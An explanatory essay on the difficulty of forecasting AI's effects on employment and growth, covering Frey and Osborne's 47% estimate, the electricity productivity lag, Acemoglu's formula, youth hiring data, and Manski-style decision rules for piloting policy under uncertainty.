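In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic. Six years later Google announced that it had self-driving cars. Frey and Osborne (2013) told this story in *The Future of Employment* and predicted that computers would soon take over truck driving. This prediction was too optimistic: ten years later, their *Generative AI and the Future of Work* reported that companies had used self-driving vehicles mainly in structured places such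 as harbours, mines and warehouses.

### The 47% estimate

The 2013 paper is famous for its estimate that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation, over "perhaps a decade or two". Other researchers used its scores to predict job losses in dozens of countries. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, reached the figure in four steps:

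1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each one as fully automatable or not.
2. They took nine ratings of each occupation from a government database, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion it needs, and fitted an algorithm that predicted the marks from the ratings.
3. They used the algorithm to give each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation.
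4. They counted the workers in occupations with a probability of at least 70%.

They tested the algorithm by fitting it to half of the 70 occupations and predicting the marks of the other half. It scored 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. But the marks were the experts' opinions, so this showed only that the experts had been consistent.

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, doubt that the experts knew the jobs well. For example, the experts marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their work includes interviewing staff and interpreting a company's results. The headline number also depends on the cut-off for high risk. The share of workers at high risk would be 64% with a cut-off of 50%, and 31% with a cut-off of 90%.

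Several researchers have since compared the scores with actual changes in employment. Coelli and Borland found that employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7% between 2013 and 2018, compared with about 11% in the others. The scores predicted slower growth, but they added nothing detectable to measures of how routine each job was, which labour economists had used for years. ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) puts the correlation between risk and job loss at 0.26, so the scores explain about 7% of the variation. By the end of 2021, the number of jobs had grown by 16% for insurance underwriters, rated among the most at risk, and fallen by 9% for recreational therapists, rated the safest. *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), by Handel at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found "little evidence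 of dramatic trends" in vulnerable occupations.

The most recent check is somewhat more favorable to the scores. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, followed 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in the low-risk ones. These averages give every occupation equal weight, whatever its size. Employment of models, one of the high-risk occupations, rose by 131%, and without them the group's average fall would have been about 6%. The period also includes the pandemic, and the 70 occupations are not typical, because they come from lists of the jobs that AI chatbots can help with most and least.

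Frey and Osborne's 47% was an estimate of what machines could do. They made "no attempt to forecast future changes in the occupational composition", and the two decades they considered run until 2033, so it would be unfair to call the figure a failed forecast of unemployment. The mistake was to read it as a prediction that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. The American economy added 16 million jobs between 2013 and 2022.

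Frey and Osborne's list of safe jobs has proved less accurate. In 2013 they rated software engineers, journalists and art directors as low risk because they thought computers couldn't do creative and social work. By 2023 they were asking whether they had underestimated automation. They also suggested that year that language models might already be close to the limit of their abilities, but by 2026, Broady and colleagues report, Spotify had announced that most of its developers only needed to review AI-written code. Frey and Osborne did take credit for listing fashion models as at risk, since companies now generate digital ones. Yet fashion models had the fastest job growth of the 70 occupations that Broady and colleagues followed. Even a correct forecast of what a machine can do may therefore be of little use in predicting how many people will do the job.

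### Thirty years of waiting for electricity

Forecasters can also be right about a technology's effects but wrong by decades about the timing. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, studied how electricity changed American factories. For about three decades before the 1920s, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

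The delay had several causes. Owners of steam-powered factories had little reason to scrap buildings and machines that still worked, so many added electric motors to the old system, with each motor turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. The large gains came when they gave every machine its own motor. They could then build light, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and shut down one section without stopping the rest. Electricity from regional utilities also became much cheaper during the First World War.

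Labour costs also mattered. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s real factory wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave owners a strong reason to use workers more efficiently. Someone in 1895 who understood motors perfectly could not have foreseen any of this.

In 1999, David and Wright used the comparison to forecast that computers might bring a similar period of fast growth. American productivity grew quickly until about 2004, but growth then slowed for more than a decade. The analogy with electricity gave good reason to expect gains from computers eventually, but it was little help in predicting how long they would last.

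Early data on AI in factories fit the same pattern. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* uses Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 and finds that manufacturers who adopted AI became less productive and less profitable at first, but saw gains later. If that is typical, disappointing results in the first few years are weak evidence that a technology won't matter.

### What economists expect from AI

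On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement on AI. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories warned that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that nearly 2,000 people had signed, from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right.

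The statement commits its signatories to very little, since every prediction in it contains "may" or "could". Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, points out that Brynjolfsson signed it alongside Daron Acemoglu, whose low estimates of AI's effect on productivity had puzzled him. Economists disagree when they have to make more specific predictions. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists from a month earlier, in which eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a loss and three expected a gain.

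Forecasts of growth differ even more. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American output by only about 1% over ten years. His method starts with a multiplication:

gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks.

He used estimates that AI could help with about 20% of tasks and that only 23% of those would be profitable to automate within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. He multiplied that share by an average cost saving of about 14.4% to get a productivity gain of 0.66%. The extra investment that follows brings the gain in output to about 1%.

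Most of the dispute is about what to put into this formula. If companies found it profitable to use AI for the whole 20%, the formula would give a productivity gain of 2.9%. In 2023, Goldman Sachs used more generous assumptions and predicted that AI would raise world output by 7% over ten years. The same year, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered a much larger change, in which AI could replace human workers in almost everything. They thought growth about ten times faster than today's was plausible then, but that nobody could be confident of it. We can't use Acemoglu's formula to judge whether they are right, because it is an approximation for small changes and does not cover AI that invents new products or speeds up research.

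The latest data rule out very little, because ordinary fluctuations in growth can hide a gain of 1% or even 7% for years. Spread over ten years, those gains add only about 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. A tenfold acceleration would be obvious, but macroeconomists do not expect one soon. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that respondents to a November 30 survey expected continued growth and most often dated the next recession to 2029 or later. They thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause. In the short run, then, they see AI mainly as an investment boom that could end badly.

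### Young workers

Any effect on jobs may appear first among people starting their careers, because a company can stop hiring more easily than it can dismiss staff. Brynjolfsson and the payroll company ADP track 4.6 million American workers in more than 730 occupations in almost real time. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported no widespread loss of jobs, but found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers.

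A gap like this does not measure how many jobs AI has removed. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each start with 100 young workers. If the exposed group shrinks to 90 and the unexposed group grows to 111, the gap is 19%, but only ten jobs have gone, and some of those ten workers may now be in the unexposed group.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. That suggests a weak economy or some other common cause, at least in Canada. These findings could all be true, since employers in different countries adopt AI at different speeds and hire under different laws.

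Measures of AI exposure are also unreliable. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023) reports that individual exposure scores explain little of the variation in unemployment between American states, and that their accuracy changes with the occupation, state and year. An economist who picks one score and one year could easily find either a strong effect or none.

### Why past data may not be enough

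Lee (2026), in *Position*, explains why economists' existing methods struggle to predict what AI will do to work. Some of the difficulty is that AI use is hard to measure. Researchers could count industrial robots and list what each was for, but one AI model may write code for one employee and draft letters for the next. The companies that know how people use it keep most of the data private.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Companies adopt AI where they expect it to be profitable, and a shortage of workers may make it profitable. If a hospital buys an AI booking system because it can't find enough receptionists, a researcher who later sees that the hospital uses AI and has few receptionists may wrongly conclude that the AI replaced them.

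Lee's most serious objection extends the one Lucas made in 1976. An economist can estimate how employers responded to past technologies and apply the result to AI, but AI's capabilities keep changing, and employers redesign jobs in response. Lee accepts that some economic models allow for a change from one set of conditions to another. But their estimates still come from observed conditions and are hard to extend when the list of tasks and occupations is changing.

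He wants machine-learning researchers to help, although he concedes that their methods also learn from past data. He suggests, for example, simulating workers with language models, and cites a team that simulated the working decisions of 8.4 million people in New York City and checked the totals against official statistics. A simulation can be run for a future that has not happened, but the simulated workers may have the language model's quirks rather than those of New Yorkers. Matching today's statistics does not show that they would respond realistically to something new.

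Hanson is more optimistic about prediction. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he hopes that experts will judge his book on brain emulations to be "mostly a reasonable application of basic results from their field". Applying basic results doesn't require data on past technologies, so Lee's objections to estimates mostly don't apply to it. If a machine can do everything a receptionist does for £5 an hour, no employer will pay a person much more than that for the same work, whether the technology is old or unprecedented.

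The problem is the word "everything". Hanson himself says that people and machines can both keep many jobs when they are very different, and that emulations are a special case because they are so similar to people. Today's AI systems are not copies of human brains. If they still need a person to check their work, and one person with AI can do what ten did before, that person's wages could rise or fall depending on how much more work customers want at the lower price. Standard theory correctly describes both outcomes but doesn't predict which we will get.

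So Hanson is probably right that economic theory will continue to apply, and Lee is right that economists lack the numbers to put into it. A government can use the theory to work out what would follow if AI became a close substitute for most workers, but not to find out how likely that is or whether it would take five years or forty.

### Incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski has long objected to policy advice that hides this kind of ignorance. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he criticised experts for making exact predictions based on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. In March 2010, for example, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that President Obama's health reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It published no range, although the reform would change the behaviour of millions of patients, employers and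 insurers.

Manski also describes *duelling certitudes*. In the 1990s one research organisation concluded that the American government should spend more on treating cocaine users, while another favoured stopping the drug near its source. Both gave their estimates with confidence. A committee that Manski chaired reviewed both studies and found neither a sound basis for policy.

His alternative is to show how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions. Suppose half of a town's unemployed people choose to take a training course. Afterwards, 60% of them have jobs, compared with 40% of those who didn't take it. How would the employment rate differ if everyone took the course rather than no one?

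| What the analyst assumes | Effect on the employment rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Between −40 and +60 points |
| The course never costs anyone a job | Between 0 and +60 points |
| The two groups would have done equally well without it, and would gain equally from it | +20 points |

The first row gives a range because nobody can observe how people would have fared had they made the opposite choice about the course. If everyone took it, the half who did take it would contribute 30 points to the employment rate and the other half anywhere from 0 to 50, so the rate would be between 30% and 80%. If no one took it, the rate would similarly be between 20% and 70%. The effect could therefore be anywhere from −40 points (30 − 70) to 60 points (80 − 20). An analyst who reports "20 points" relies entirely on the assumption in the last row, which is doubtful here because keener people may have signed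 up.

Whether a range as wide as Manski's is useful depends on the decision, and sometimes every number in it leads to the same choice. The usual complaint about his approach is that such wide ranges don't help a politician who has to choose. Manski repeats a story in which President Lyndon Johnson replied that ranges are for cattle when an economist offered him a range.

### A choice that survives the disagreement

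Suppose a theory predicts that a reform will work, and a government can adopt the reform everywhere, pilot it first, or do nothing. The payoffs are invented and measured in whatever unit the government cares about.

| | Theory right | Theory wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full adoption | 10 | −20 |
| Pilot, then expand or stop | 6 | −2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the theory is right, the pilot produces less benefit than full adoption because most people get the benefits later. But it lets the government find out with only small losses if the theory is wrong, and stop.

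Let *p* be the chance that the theory is right. On average, full adoption yields 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20, and the pilot yields 6*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 2. The pilot beats doing nothing when 8*p* > 2, so *p* must be above 25%. Full adoption beats the pilot when 22*p* > 18, so *p* must be above about 82%.

| Chance that the theory is right | Full adoption | Pilot | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
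| 20% | −14.0 | −0.4 | Nothing |
| 33% | −10.1 | 0.6 | Pilot |
| 54% | −3.8 | 2.3 | Pilot |
| 71% | 1.3 | 3.7 | Pilot |
| 90% | 7.0 | 5.2 | Full adoption |

The three middle rows show the base rates from the invented record of designed markets and national programmes. With these payoffs, a government should run the pilot whether the right base rate is 33% or 71%, even if analysts disagree about which to use.

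A government can choose without putting a number on *p*. One cautious rule is to pick the option with the best worst case. Under that rule, the government would do nothing here and would reject almost any risky reform. Manski often recommends *minimax regret* instead, which means picking the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded. Full adoption has a regret of 20 if the theory is wrong, and doing nothing has a regret of 10 if the theory is right. The pilot's largest regret is 4, so the government would choose the pilot.

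Manski also points out that governments don't have to treat everyone alike. If a government adopted the reform in a third of the country and each region's result did not depend on the others, its largest regret would be about 6.7, lower than if it adopted the reform everywhere or nowhere. Choosing the regions at random would also make it easier to learn whether the reform worked.

These results depend on the payoffs, and people who disagree about the theory will often disagree about the payoffs too. If fully adopting a reform that failed meant a loss of 5 instead of 20, the pilot would be best only at probabilities between 25% and 43%, and the dispute over the base rate would matter a great deal.

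### When a pilot misleads

The example also assumes that the pilot's result is correct. But a pilot of job-search help may look successful because it does not count the people who lose out. Suppose the pilot sometimes looks successful even when the theory is wrong, and the government then adopts the reform everywhere and loses 20.

| How often the pilot hides a failure | Chances for which the pilot is the best choice |
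|---|---|
| Never | 25% to 82% |
| One time in four | 52% to 77% |
| Half the time | 65% to 69% |

If the pilot misses a failure more than about 56% of the time, it is never the best choice. A pilot's reliability may therefore matter more than the base rate. Governments can also improve that reliability, for example by running the pilot in whole towns. Stockholm went further and tried its congestion charge on the entire city for seven months. That gave drivers, bus services and traffic on side streets time to adjust, and the city could still have ended the charge permanently.

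Some decisions are hard or impossible to reverse. A government can end a road charge in a day, but it can't easily take back pensions it has promised, and a company that publishes an AI model for anyone to download can't recall the copies. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision is irreversible and more information will arrive later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves this value out, so it makes irreversible decisions look better than they are.

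Waiting for a pilot's results can also reduce the benefits of a reform. If delay cut the pilot's payoff from 6 to 2 when the theory is right, the pilot would be the best choice only if the theory had between a 50% and 69% chance of being right. Doing nothing can also lead to losses. Suppose the reform is a scheme to support workers who lose their jobs to AI, and the theory predicts that many will need it. If a government that does nothing would lose 5 when the theory is right, and the pilot's payoff is still 6, the pilot becomes worthwhile at a chance of about 15% instead of 25%.

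Korinek argues in the Stanford release that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, but that with AI "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". He is on leave at Anthropic, an AI company, but people with no such tie have signed the same statement. Hanson thinks emulations could arrive within five years of the first clear signs, so he similarly advises people to acquire assets or insurance beforehand instead of waiting for a warning. Such preparations are attractive because they cost little if the forecast is wrong.

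The British writer David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that while a technology is new, people can still change how it develops, but they can't yet see what is wrong with it. By the time they can, too many people depend on it. American factory owners had a mild form of this problem, because the buildings they had put up for steam kept them from using electricity well.

### Stages, forecasts and monitoring

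Staged adoption suits reforms that a government controls. The government can try AI in a few benefits offices, or a new retraining scheme in a few regions, and expand if the results are good. With a technology that companies sell to the whole world at once, it can stage only its own response, such as who gets support and how much. Staging also gives opponents time to organise, as the teachers' union did in Kenya, though it can be useful to learn about opposition before a policy covers the whole country.

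We learn more from each stage if someone has published a forecast first. Without one, supporters can call almost any result a success. Lee proposes public competitions in which teams use the same data to predict employment, wages and the adoption of AI, with labour-market specialists deciding what to predict. He would score the forecasts repeatedly as results come in, using a rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Under the *Brier score*, for instance, a forecaster who gives a 90% chance to something that doesn't happen loses 0.81 points, while one who gives it 60% loses 0.36. Lee also wants forecasters to report the chance of bad outcomes as well as the average outcome, because a 10% chance that an occupation collapses calls for a different policy from a small decline that everyone expects.

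These competitions would have helped with the 47% estimate, which nobody could score because Frey and Osborne gave no date by which a given share of jobs should have gone. But such competitions favour questions with quick answers, and the effects that matter most may take decades. A forecaster with an excellent record on next year's employment may have no skill at predicting employment in 2045.

Monitoring helps where forecasts are poor, provided that officials choose indicators that move early. Factory productivity showed little benefit from electricity for thirty years, but officials counting the factories that had given each machine its own motor would have seen the change coming much earlier. For AI, hiring of young workers and the tasks that companies actually hand to machines are probably better early signs than total employment. They are also noisier, as the conflicting results from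 America, France and Canada show, so a government that reacts to every movement will often be responding to random variation.

A government can guard against that by deciding in advance what would change its policy. For example, it might announce that it will extend wage insurance if employment among young people in exposed occupations falls by a stated amount in most regions for a full year. Choosing the threshold still takes judgement, but officials would make it before they knew whom the result would embarrass.
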